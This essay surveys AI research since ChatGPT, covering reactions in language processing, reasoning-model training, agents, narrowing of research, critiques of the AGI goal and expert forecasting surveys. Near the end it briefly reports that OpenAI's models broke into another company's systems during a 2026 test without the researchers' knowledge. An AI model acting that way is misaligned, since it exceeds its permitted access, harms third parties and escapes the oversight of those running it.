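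Not all academic researchers followed the companies into this work. Sam Bowman, then at New York University and later at the AI company Anthropic, recalled that people frowned on studies mainly about GPT-3. OpenAI had kept the code private and charged for access. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, considered making a new benchmark for GPT-3 but decided this would amount to testing a company's product for free. Bowman also said that industry researchers working on scaling had never had close ties to academic language processing, and that the two groups came to see the field differently because they seldom talked. This divide was more between companies and universities than between subfields.

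After ChatGPT's release, researchers found it harder to stay away from general systems. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, said that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy of Yale thought ChatGPT had overtaken entire types of research, whereas researchers were used to a rival beating them to a single project. At a large conference on natural language processing a week after the release, people asked whether the conference would be the last one held.

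Potts gave sentiment classification as an example. Researchers had built special programs to decide whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative emotion, and he had spent much of his time on the problem. By 2025 most of the field was studying how to generate language, and sentiment classification had become peripheral.

Paper counts suggest that the older problems became less important but did not disappear. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), papers on large language models at one language conference rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Neural machine translation, once the leading topic there, peaked around 2019 and then levelled off. The number of papers on correcting grammar and picking out names in text stayed low and steady, so their share of the conference fell.

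The people Quanta interviewed changed direction in different ways:

- Beltagy's institute built OLMo, a language model that outsiders can inspect in full.
- Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Her manager told her that the research team would now either train foundation models or teach them to follow instructions. She later founded her own company.
- Julian Michael, who had studied language processing for his doctorate, moved to alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.
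- Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, spent most of 2024 studying what the models could not do. She had found that GPT models which seemed good at multiplication became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers.

Doctoral students had less freedom to choose. Callison-Burch said some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student at Pennsylvania, said those who had already started their dissertations had to change course sharply, though nobody he knew quit.

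McCoy complained that researchers had become "LLM-ologists", experts on a few products whose training data they could not see. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University accepted that this described her own work, but argued that nobody could now explain language without also explaining what these models do. Rogers was less worried about the field's future, because she didn't think anyone had solved language. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India described a remaining problem with some developers' plans to let a model work in English and translate its output into Indian languages. A literal Hindi translation of a maths problem about sharing a key lime pie would puzzle most people in India.

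The nineteen recollections show that the people who ended many of a subfield's separate tasks mostly came from outside it. The recollections are not enough to establish how common each reaction was.

### How a model learns to reason

A network trained only to predict the next word will continue a text but may not do what the user asked. OpenAI therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Researchers had developed this method largely on games and robot control. For ChatGPT, people compared answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward.

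This takes a lot of human labour. In its report *Future of AI Research*, AAAI (2025) calls the cost of employing thousands of human evaluators a major bottleneck. In mathematics and programming, however, a computer can often check the answer. Companies used such checks to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 but did not explain its training in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method in January 2025. It trained a version called R1-Zero as follows:

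1. Take a language model that has already learned to predict text, and give it a problem with a known answer.
2. Have it write a group of separate attempts, each with working and a final answer.
3. Let a simple program give each attempt a reward *r*, mainly for a correct answer.
4. Calculate how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group: *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
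5. Adjust the network's weights to make the text of attempts with a positive *A* more likely and the text of the others less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps the model from changing too much at once.
6. Repeat with many more problems.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two of them correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for a correct attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be ones that the model solves only some of the time.

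Nobody wrote examples of good reasoning for R1-Zero, but its working became longer during training and it began to check earlier steps. On a difficult American school mathematics contest, its score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the score was 86.7%.

Taking the most common answer is a crude kind of search. DeepSeek also tried the more elaborate search that AlphaGo had used in Go, but gave it up. A text can continue in far more ways than a Go game can, and the team found it hard to train a network to judge partly finished reasoning.

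DeepMind also brought in formal logic. Its AlphaProof (2024) combined a language model and reinforcement learning with a program that checks every step of a proof, much as Wolfgang Bibel had suggested six years earlier. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and DeepMind worked in ordinary language and solved five of that year's six problems within the contestants' time limit.

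The later models needed no formal language, but people had to check their proofs by reading them. AAAI distinguishes such plausible reasoning, which may be wrong, from formal reasoning, which guarantees its conclusions if the premises are true. Engineers still rely on formal reasoning to verify computer chips and software.

### Agents

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on something outside itself. Most recent software agents run in a loop. A language model receives the goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It writes down what to do next and requests a tool. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. Many models also accept images, so a tool can return a screenshot.

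Perception, planning, language and action all take place in this loop. The model can revise the plan whenever a result is unexpected, although the new plan may not be better.

In 2022, Google researchers built SayCan, a system that chose actions for a robot in an office kitchen. For each of the robot's skills, a language model estimated how useful the skill would be as the next step, and another network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimated the chance that it would work from where the robot was. SayCan multiplied the two estimates, and the robot used the skill with the highest result. If someone asked for a cup on a table across the room, "Pick up the cup" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, which gives 0.06. "Go to the table" might score 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.27, so the robot would go to the table first.

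SayCan dealt with one difficulty in fetching a cup, which is that a planner needs to know how likely each action is to succeed. In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of requests and carried it out for 74%. In the real kitchen, it carried out the sequence for only 60% of requests. The researchers had given the robot a fixed list of skills, so it could not invent new ones.

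Other developers divide the work among several agents. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) describes teams in which one agent plans, another writes code and a third criticises the result. It lists what such teams need, including shared definitions and ways to resolve conflicts. The engineers of DARPA's Pilot's Associate discovered the same needs in the 1980s.

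### Is this the integration that critics wanted?

A company that sells one assistant for many purposes has to study how the assistant's components work together, a question Ronald Brachman thought a divided field would neglect. At a discussion reported by the Computing Community Consortium (2025), the organisation behind the 2019 roadmap, panellists said large language models had sped up work on several old goals, including integrated intelligence.

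Research topics have moved in the same direction. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to group papers from 2020 to 2025 by subject. It reports a shift from improving network designs towards combining perception, reasoning and interaction.

But the parts of the new systems share information mostly inside one trained network or through ordinary text. The roadmap had called for a science that could predict what a combination of parts can do, whereas developers find this out by testing. AAAI says the field focuses more on behaviour that emerges from training than on properties that engineers have designed and validated, and that this makes good testing more important than ever.

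The new systems are also much more capable in software than in the physical world. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI, which Alan Mackworth chaired, explains why text may not be enough. People seldom write down the everyday knowledge they assume everyone shares, and watching a video doesn't teach a robot how its own actions change things. The chapter concluded in March 2025 that nobody could yet build a physical agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, although researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks.

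Aaron Sloman would probably have seen progress in an agent that can explain why its plan failed. His ladder scenes also required the explanation to come from the same knowledge that stopped the robot from climbing. A language model can give a convincing reason for an action that had a different cause, so an examiner would have to change the ladder and check whether the robot's behaviour and explanation changed together.

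### Who can build such systems

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Jensen and colleagues quote this as an example of confidence in scaling. The claim also implies that each equal gain in intelligence requires several times the resources of the one before. If one gain requires a tenfold increase in resources, three gains require a thousandfold increase.

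Few organisations can pay for that. By Stanford University's count, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the power of technology companies, argues that the largest firms hold a disproportionate share of the computing power, data and skilled people, as well as the means of making money from AI. It adds that their strong presence at the main machine learning conferences pulls academic research towards their interests.

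Companies also publish less about their most important models. Google described the Transformer in enough detail for others to build one. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek's account of R1 was an exception, though it left out much about the training data. Tal Linzen, who works at both New York University and Google, told Quanta that scientific discussion becomes confusing when some participants have a stake in a company worth billions.

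Universities can still test commercial models, as Choi did, and study languages and users that companies neglect. AAAI thinks they have a natural role in ethics and safety because they have no duty to shareholders. But it asks whether they need much larger computing budgets for this work, and whether partnerships with companies would create too great a conflict of interest.

Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta that the barrier to entry had both fallen and risen. Researchers can learn a good deal by probing a model without knowing neural networks in detail, but probing the large ones takes computing power that many universities don't have. Beltagy compared the models to the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists need for certain experiments no matter how good their ideas are. But physicists from many countries share the collider, whereas a company can change or withdraw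 its model whenever it likes.

### Is AI research narrowing?

Concern that AI research was narrowing began before ChatGPT. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* describes a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues that measured the variety of subjects in the abstracts of about 100,000 AI papers from a preprint server. Variety grew from the late 2000s, levelled off in the mid-2010s and then began to fall, even though researchers were publishing far more papers.

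About 20% of AI papers from 2020 had at least one author from a company. These papers were cited more than the others. They also covered a narrower range of subjects, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers. Research at some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, was also less varied than their size would suggest, and these universities collaborated most with companies.

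Two later studies used different measures and found a similar trend:

- *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divided AI research into topics and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every topic has an equal share of the research and approaches 1 if one topic has nearly all of it. The coefficient fell until about 2012 and then rose. The researchers suggest that deep learning may have overshadowed other topics.
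- *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers. In computer science the average difference between papers shrank almost steadily from 2015 to 2025, while in physics and mathematics it hardly changed.

The comparison of vocabulary used the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *P* and *Q* are the proportions in which two papers use various terms, and *M* is the average of the two, the distance is

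√(½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*))

The distance is 0 if the papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. If one paper is only about attention and another is half about attention and half about logic, the distance is about 0.56.

The steady decline suggests that ChatGPT did not start the narrowing. But the figure covers all of computer science, and part of the similarity between papers comes from their standard format.

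Measures of topic also do not show whether researchers are using fewer methods or studying fewer problems. A paper on robot planning and one on translation may both count as research on language models, though thirty years earlier they would have used different techniques and appeared at different conferences. The evidence that researchers have converged on similar methods is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are studying fewer problems.

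### The case against a single goal

Some researchers object to the goal of AGI as much as to the method. In a 2025 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one term for different goals and believe they agree |
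| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about which abilities matter as purely technical |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money selects a goal that has little scientific or social merit |
| Generality debt | Developers use a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for |
| Normalized exclusion | Other disciplines, affected communities and poorer institutions have no say |

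OpenAI's public definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work. According to reports in December 2024, OpenAI had agreed on a different test with its partner Microsoft, under which it would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet this test by being very good at a few lucrative tasks.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think the pursuit of AGI makes disciplinary silos worse, because AI researchers claim to be reproducing human intelligence while ignoring debates about it in psychology and cognitive science. They add that people who expect one model to be expert in everything have less reason to consult experts. Bibel and Brachman had earlier thought that a shared interest in whole minds would bring specialists together.

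The 2025 paper "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them in many ways, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. It also recommends spreading computing power more evenly across goals instead of devoting most of it to AGI. If the field wants one overall aim, the paper proposes supporting and benefiting human beings.

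That aim is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it just as much. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more convincing about specific goals, since a test can show that software doesn't help nurses find drug errors but usually can't disprove a claim of progress towards AGI. They concede that defining AGI better might work, but reject that solution mainly because the term has become so tied to hype that careful definitions may not help.

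They didn't compare projects that aimed at AGI with similar projects that didn't, so they can't show how much harm the goal itself causes. Researchers chased benchmark scores in speech recognition and vision long before AGI was a popular aim.

### Did concentration produce the progress?

The main reply to these critics is that AI advanced quickly because so many people worked on one approach. They could share software, chips and trained models, and an improvement made for one task often helped with others. The OECD essay accepts that concentration might be efficient, because it keeps researchers out of dead ends. It also notes that Klinger and colleagues could not measure the harm from the loss of variety.

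Choi's experience with common-sense knowledge supports the reply. She judged GPT-2's answers almost worthless. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large, and she judged about two-thirds of its answers good. A field that divided its money equally among a hundred approaches might never have found this out. Philip Kitcher had identified the same weakness in his model of the division of labour, which works badly when a method yields little until many people use it.

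Kitcher's algebra also supports more variety as a field grows, because with more researchers it becomes worth assigning some to a weaker second method. If *k*, the rate at which extra researchers help, is 0.01 and there are 100 researchers, the second method is worth working on only if its best possible chance of success is at least 37% of the leading method's. With 300 researchers, 5% is enough. A growing field should therefore support less promising methods than a small one should, but variety in AI fell while the field grew.

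Goldfeder and colleagues write that "homogeneity kills research". They say that most leading general systems produce text one piece at a time, so small errors build up. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal error, a 1,000-piece answer will avoid one 37% of the time, and a 10,000-piece answer almost never will. But this only holds if a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often correct their working, so the calculation overstates the problem for them. The problem is more serious for agents, which can't always undo actions such as deleting a file or dropping a cup.

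Critics also disagree about which other approaches to support. Jensen and colleagues list six possibilities, including robots that learn through their bodies, chips modelled on nerve cells, and neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus consider that combination the most promising route to robust reasoning, but Richard Sutton told Nature that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts was "probably a mistake".

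The AAAI panel's report devotes one chapter to the diversity of research approaches. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics. The chapter on reasoning describes formal logic as much less fashionable than generative AI, despite its record in engineering.

The panel also surveyed 475 people. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 77% thought it very important to integrate learning with reasoning, and 62% thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly in universities and only 19% in corporate research, so the survey is weak evidence of what the builders of the largest models believe. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving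 Human-Like AI* reports that, of those who thought the gap between public perception and reality was holding back research, 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research.

Jensen and colleagues want funders to support work on alternatives alongside the current approach. They note that American federal money kept earlier alternatives going long before anyone knew which would succeed. Small experiments cost little compared with a company's largest training run, so a modest fund could support many of them. However, small experiments would have been a poor way to judge neural networks before 2012, and they may be just as misleading about another method that works well only at a large scale.

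## How specialists forecast general intelligence, 2006 to 2026

How much funders should spend on alternatives to the current approach depends partly on how close that approach is to general intelligence. Governments and journalists usually ask AI researchers, most of whom know one subfield well. Their answers since 2008 are the most direct test of whether specialists misjudge AI as a whole.

### Two reasons to doubt a forecaster

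Specialists know the unsolved problems of their own subfield best. A researcher in machine translation may assume that other subfields have similar lists of problems, and that people will have to solve them one at a time. If a general method then solves many of them at once, her forecast for general intelligence will have been too late.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), gave an early form of this argument. He thought the greatest danger of AI was that "people conclude too early that they understand it". The warning was general, and it applies equally to someone who is sure that machines will soon match people. But specialists are especially vulnerable to this mistake, because they do understand part of the subject and can take that for an understanding of the whole.

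The opposite worry is that surveying only people who choose to work on general intelligence may produce dates that are too early. Few would give up a secure career in computer vision for it unless they thought they might live to see results. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect human-level machines early.

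If either worry is justified, AGI researchers will give earlier dates than specialists, so a difference between the two groups' dates can't show which group is wrong.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, Alan Mackworth, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind the driverless car Stanley. The list does not include Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg or Marcus Hutter, who were prominent in the new AGI community.

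*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would improve themselves faster and faster, and about a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

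David McAllester, a member of the panel, wrote on his blog that no one could really predict when human-level AI would arrive. In the post, which Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes, he also recalled that John McCarthy's usual estimate was between five and five hundred years.

The panel's co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, later recalled in the slides for his talk *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

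Researchers had therefore changed their minds about the whole field largely because of progress in one part of it. That could be the error the critics describe, but it could also be sensible. If a general machine needs sight, and sight has been furthest behind, a breakthrough in vision should bring forward the forecast for the whole machine. The panel may have been wrong to be comfortable while so much depended on a part that could improve quickly.

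### Did AGI researchers expect it sooner?

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". Replies came from 170 people, about 31% of those invited.

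The table combines the medians from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014; reposted in 2025) with response rates from AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. AI Impacts is a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of AI.

| Group | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on AGI | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
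| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

AI Impacts lists the most-cited researchers' 50% date as 2040 instead of 2050. This is probably a copying error, because all three dates it lists for them match its dates for the four groups combined. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed such surveys in 2016, also gives 2050.

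Respondents from the AGI conference expected human-level machines sooner, by eight to ten years at the median. They made up 72 of the 170 respondents, and their median of 2040 was also the combined median, which became the survey's best-known result. Only 29 respondents were among the most-cited researchers. Walsh noted that the AGI group was also the keenest to take part.

Still, ten years is a modest difference for a forecast of this kind. The two groups' average 50% dates, unlike their medians, were almost the same, at 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited researchers. A few very late answers can raise an average considerably, but the figures show that the AGI group included people who expected a long wait.

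The groups disagreed much more about what would happen after machines reached human level. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass people within 30 years of that point. On the PT-AI website's results page, the median answer is 90% for the AGI group and 50% for the most-cited researchers. People who choose to work on general intelligence therefore seem to expect it only slightly sooner than other researchers do, but to be more confident that machines will then greatly surpass people.

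### What language researchers thought of one another

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed a single subfield, natural language processing, in May and June of that year. They asked for opinions on disputed questions rather than forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Respondents split almost exactly in half over whether AGI was an important concern, whether language models understand language, and whether solving the subfield's problems would require building in linguistic structure.

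The survey also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. They greatly overestimated how many believed that scaling could solve real-world problems and that benchmarks were useful. They underestimated support for linguistic structure, built-in assumptions and work with other disciplines.

These specialists attended the same conferences and reviewed one another's papers. They probably judged their colleagues' opinions by the most prominent work, much of which came from companies that were scaling up their models. A specialist who says "nobody in my field believes that" may therefore be wrong even about what the field believes.

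The majority's doubts about scaling soon looked weak. ChatGPT appeared five months after the survey closed and superseded much of the subfield's work. But the survey is also evidence against a simple version of the complaint about specialists, because half of the respondents took AGI seriously even before ChatGPT. Working in the same subfield had not led them to the same view of AGI.

### The AI Impacts surveys

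AI Impacts has produced the longest series of forecasts, from four surveys of people who publish at leading machine learning and AI conferences. It asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider only whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone would use them.

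Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), describe how the team turned the answers from 2023 into a date:

1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 10 years.
2. The team fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs.
3. It averaged everyone's curves.
4. It read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

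The published date is therefore not a typical respondent's answer. The gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't fit all three of a person's points exactly. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that other reasonable choices in the fitting and averaging would give other dates.

How the team asked for the three pairs of years and probabilities mattered even more. The team gave a randomly chosen half of the respondents the probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half the years and asked for probabilities. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, in about 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

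| Survey taken | Responses | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The team published the last of these surveys in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says that about 10% of the researchers invited had replied, compared with 15% in 2023. The team thought the sample probably underrepresented the leading AI companies, because they publish less and less at the conferences it sampled. So as general systems moved into companies, surveys of published researchers missed more of the people who built them. Those people know more about unreleased systems, but they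 are also likely to be more optimistic, for the reasons Walsh gave.

The surveys also asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. The respondents were much less comfortable than the panel of 2009 had been. People worried about AI might have been more willing to take part, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 median was also 5% among those who had thought little about the effects of machines smarter than people.

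### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the last two date columns is puzzling. In 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all occupations to be fully automatable until 2116. Both questions concerned what was feasible, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the difference.

The answers to the 2016 survey's two questions, one about tasks and one about occupations, were 45 and 120 years, although on a natural reading the dates should be close together. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations, cutting and explaining risks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person can also do the surgeon's job. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions as logically equivalent.

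Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but the questions differed in ways that could matter. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) suggests that thinking through examples may have changed people's expectations.

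This second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gap. The phrase "every task" is abstract, and a respondent can answer by picturing a typical task or one very capable machine. Someone who has just named the hardest job she can think of knows that a machine must first be able to do that job. If she chose a children's nurse or a politician, she may not be able to imagine a machine that could do that work.

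Combining the probabilities makes the difference larger. Suppose there are only ten occupations, and each has a 50% chance of being automatable by 2050. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them will be automatable is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For an even chance of automating all ten, each would need a chance of about 93%. But if a single general method would automate them all, they would become automatable together or not at all, and the chance for the whole set would still be 50%.

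Respondents who work through occupations one by one are likely to think of separate problems and so give later dates than those who think of a general machine. On this reading, the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) reflects the same disagreement found in the calls for integration, over whether general intelligence consists of many separate parts or arrives largely at once. The survey can't confirm this, because it didn't ask respondents what they had imagined. AI Impacts could test it by showing the list of occupations to half of the respondents who get the question about tasks, before they answer it.

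Another possibility is that an occupation really is more than its tasks. Someone has to decide which task comes next, notice when an earlier one has gone wrong, and take responsibility for the result. Ronald Brachman made the same point about intelligence and its components. AI research is one such occupation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds that leading companies are close to handing AI systems the execution of research work, such as writing code, but a researcher also has to choose what is worth studying. Such choices are arguably tasks too, in which case a machine that could do "every task" could make them.

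### Estimates from one's own area

Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. From this the team calculated how long the rest would take at the same speed. If someone has worked for *y* years and the area has covered a fraction *f* of the distance, the time remaining is

*y*(1 − *f*) / *f*

Someone who has seen 40% of the distance covered in 12 years would have 18 years to go.

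In 2023, the team's estimate from what respondents had seen in their own areas had a median of 19 years. The direct question about every task gave 24 years, and the question about every occupation gave 93. The first estimate is the earliest of the three, which is some evidence against the argument that specialists are pessimistic because they know the difficulties of their own area.

The figures suggest a different mistake. A median of 19 years means that half of the answers implied a longer wait for the respondent's own area. If general intelligence needs all the areas, it can't arrive before the slowest is finished, which should take much longer than 19 years. Yet the direct forecast for every task was only five years later than the median for a single area. Respondents may have imagined an average area rather than the last one, or expected progress to accelerate, which the calculation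 ignored. About 60% said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

### Will scaling be enough?

By 2025, surveys covered methods as well as dates. In AAAI's survey, whose 475 respondents were mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone with this view could still expect AGI soon by another method.

It is hard to say whether later events have supported them. Companies used more computing power, but also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and connected them to tools. Supporters of scaling can count these changes as the same approach on a larger scale, while sceptics can count them as the additional ideas that scaling needed. The survey didn't define "current approaches" precisely enough to settle which reading is right.

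In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five.

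In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were sure existing methods were enough. Since 66% thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, at least 18% must have held both opinions. Either they expected a breakthrough very soon or they hadn't compared their two answers. The poll was small and is weak evidence about the field, but the inconsistency resembles the one between tasks and occupations.

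### Forecasts and outcomes

None of the 50% dates has arrived yet, so it is too early to call them wrong. Forecasts about the next few years are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel for this purpose, described in its *Introducing LEAP*. The institute collects probabilities for specific events from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (generalists with a good record of prediction), and later measures how accurate the forecasts were.

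In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is the best evidence that experts have been too cautious, but it is limited to benchmarks, and companies work hard to raise their scores on those. A model can improve on a programming test without improving as much at managing a project or repairing a pipe.

Narrow expertise probably does not explain the caution either, because people with less expertise were even more cautious. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave it 8%. The caution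 may come more from a general expectation that the world changes gradually than from the division into subfields.

The AI Impacts dates offer a rougher check. If forecasters had already taken account of everything they knew, their revisions should have been about as likely to make the date later as earlier. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved earlier in all three later surveys, by one year, then thirteen, then five. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the direction alone is weak evidence. The thirteen-year move is stronger evidence because of its size. It came in the year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that many researchers had not expected such a system so soon.

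By December 2024, this broad sample of researchers had moved its forecast to 2042, close to the 2040 that people at the AGI conference had given twelve years earlier for a less demanding standard. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), methods that don't rely on researchers' opinions, such as prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power, now have earlier central estimates, in the 2030s. Their agreement doesn't prove the forecasts right, since the models assume that computing power matters most, and traders in the markets read the same news as everyone else.

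Specialists have also sometimes been too optimistic, judging by their later forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 narrower milestones from the 2016 survey. By 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 team had reworded many of the questions.

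People who worked on whole minds have a worse record of predicting dates. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast failed. In 2004, Aaron Sloman allowed 20 years for a robot with many human abilities, and those years passed without one. Both men thought hard about how the parts of intelligence fit together. This helped Sloman describe what was missing, but it didn't help him estimate how long the work would take.

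Some sceptical claims have also held up. Gary Marcus's 2022 forecast that general human-level AI was probably still decades away looks weaker now, but no result has refuted it. The embodied AI chapter of AAAI's report was right to treat physical work as a separate difficulty, because the largest gains since then have come in software. The 2009 panel doubted that people would lose control of AI systems on a large scale, and that hasn't happened. However, the Greek news site Insider.gr, citing a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a 2026 test without the knowledge of the researchers running it.

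Even in October 2026, more than three-quarters of the researchers in the Cybernews poll did not think that AGI existed. A month earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested that the company's newest model might mark the beginning of the AGI era. The researchers and Brockman were judging the same systems, but they differed over how much of human ability a machine must have to count as AGI.

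## How the study of AI risk divided into specialisms, 2015 to 2026

Research on AI risk also split into specialisms, the two largest of which are AI safety and AI ethics. It did so even though people who study the dangers of AI have good reason to look at AI as a whole, because the harm a system does depends on how its abilities work together and on where people use it. They also don't have to settle first whether a system counts as AGI, because it can do harm either way.

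### Safety and ethics

AI safety is mainly about highly capable systems that people might misuse or lose control of. Its early writers, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worried about machines far more intelligent than people. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities connected such worries to ordinary machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described five problems, all of which could arise with a household robot:

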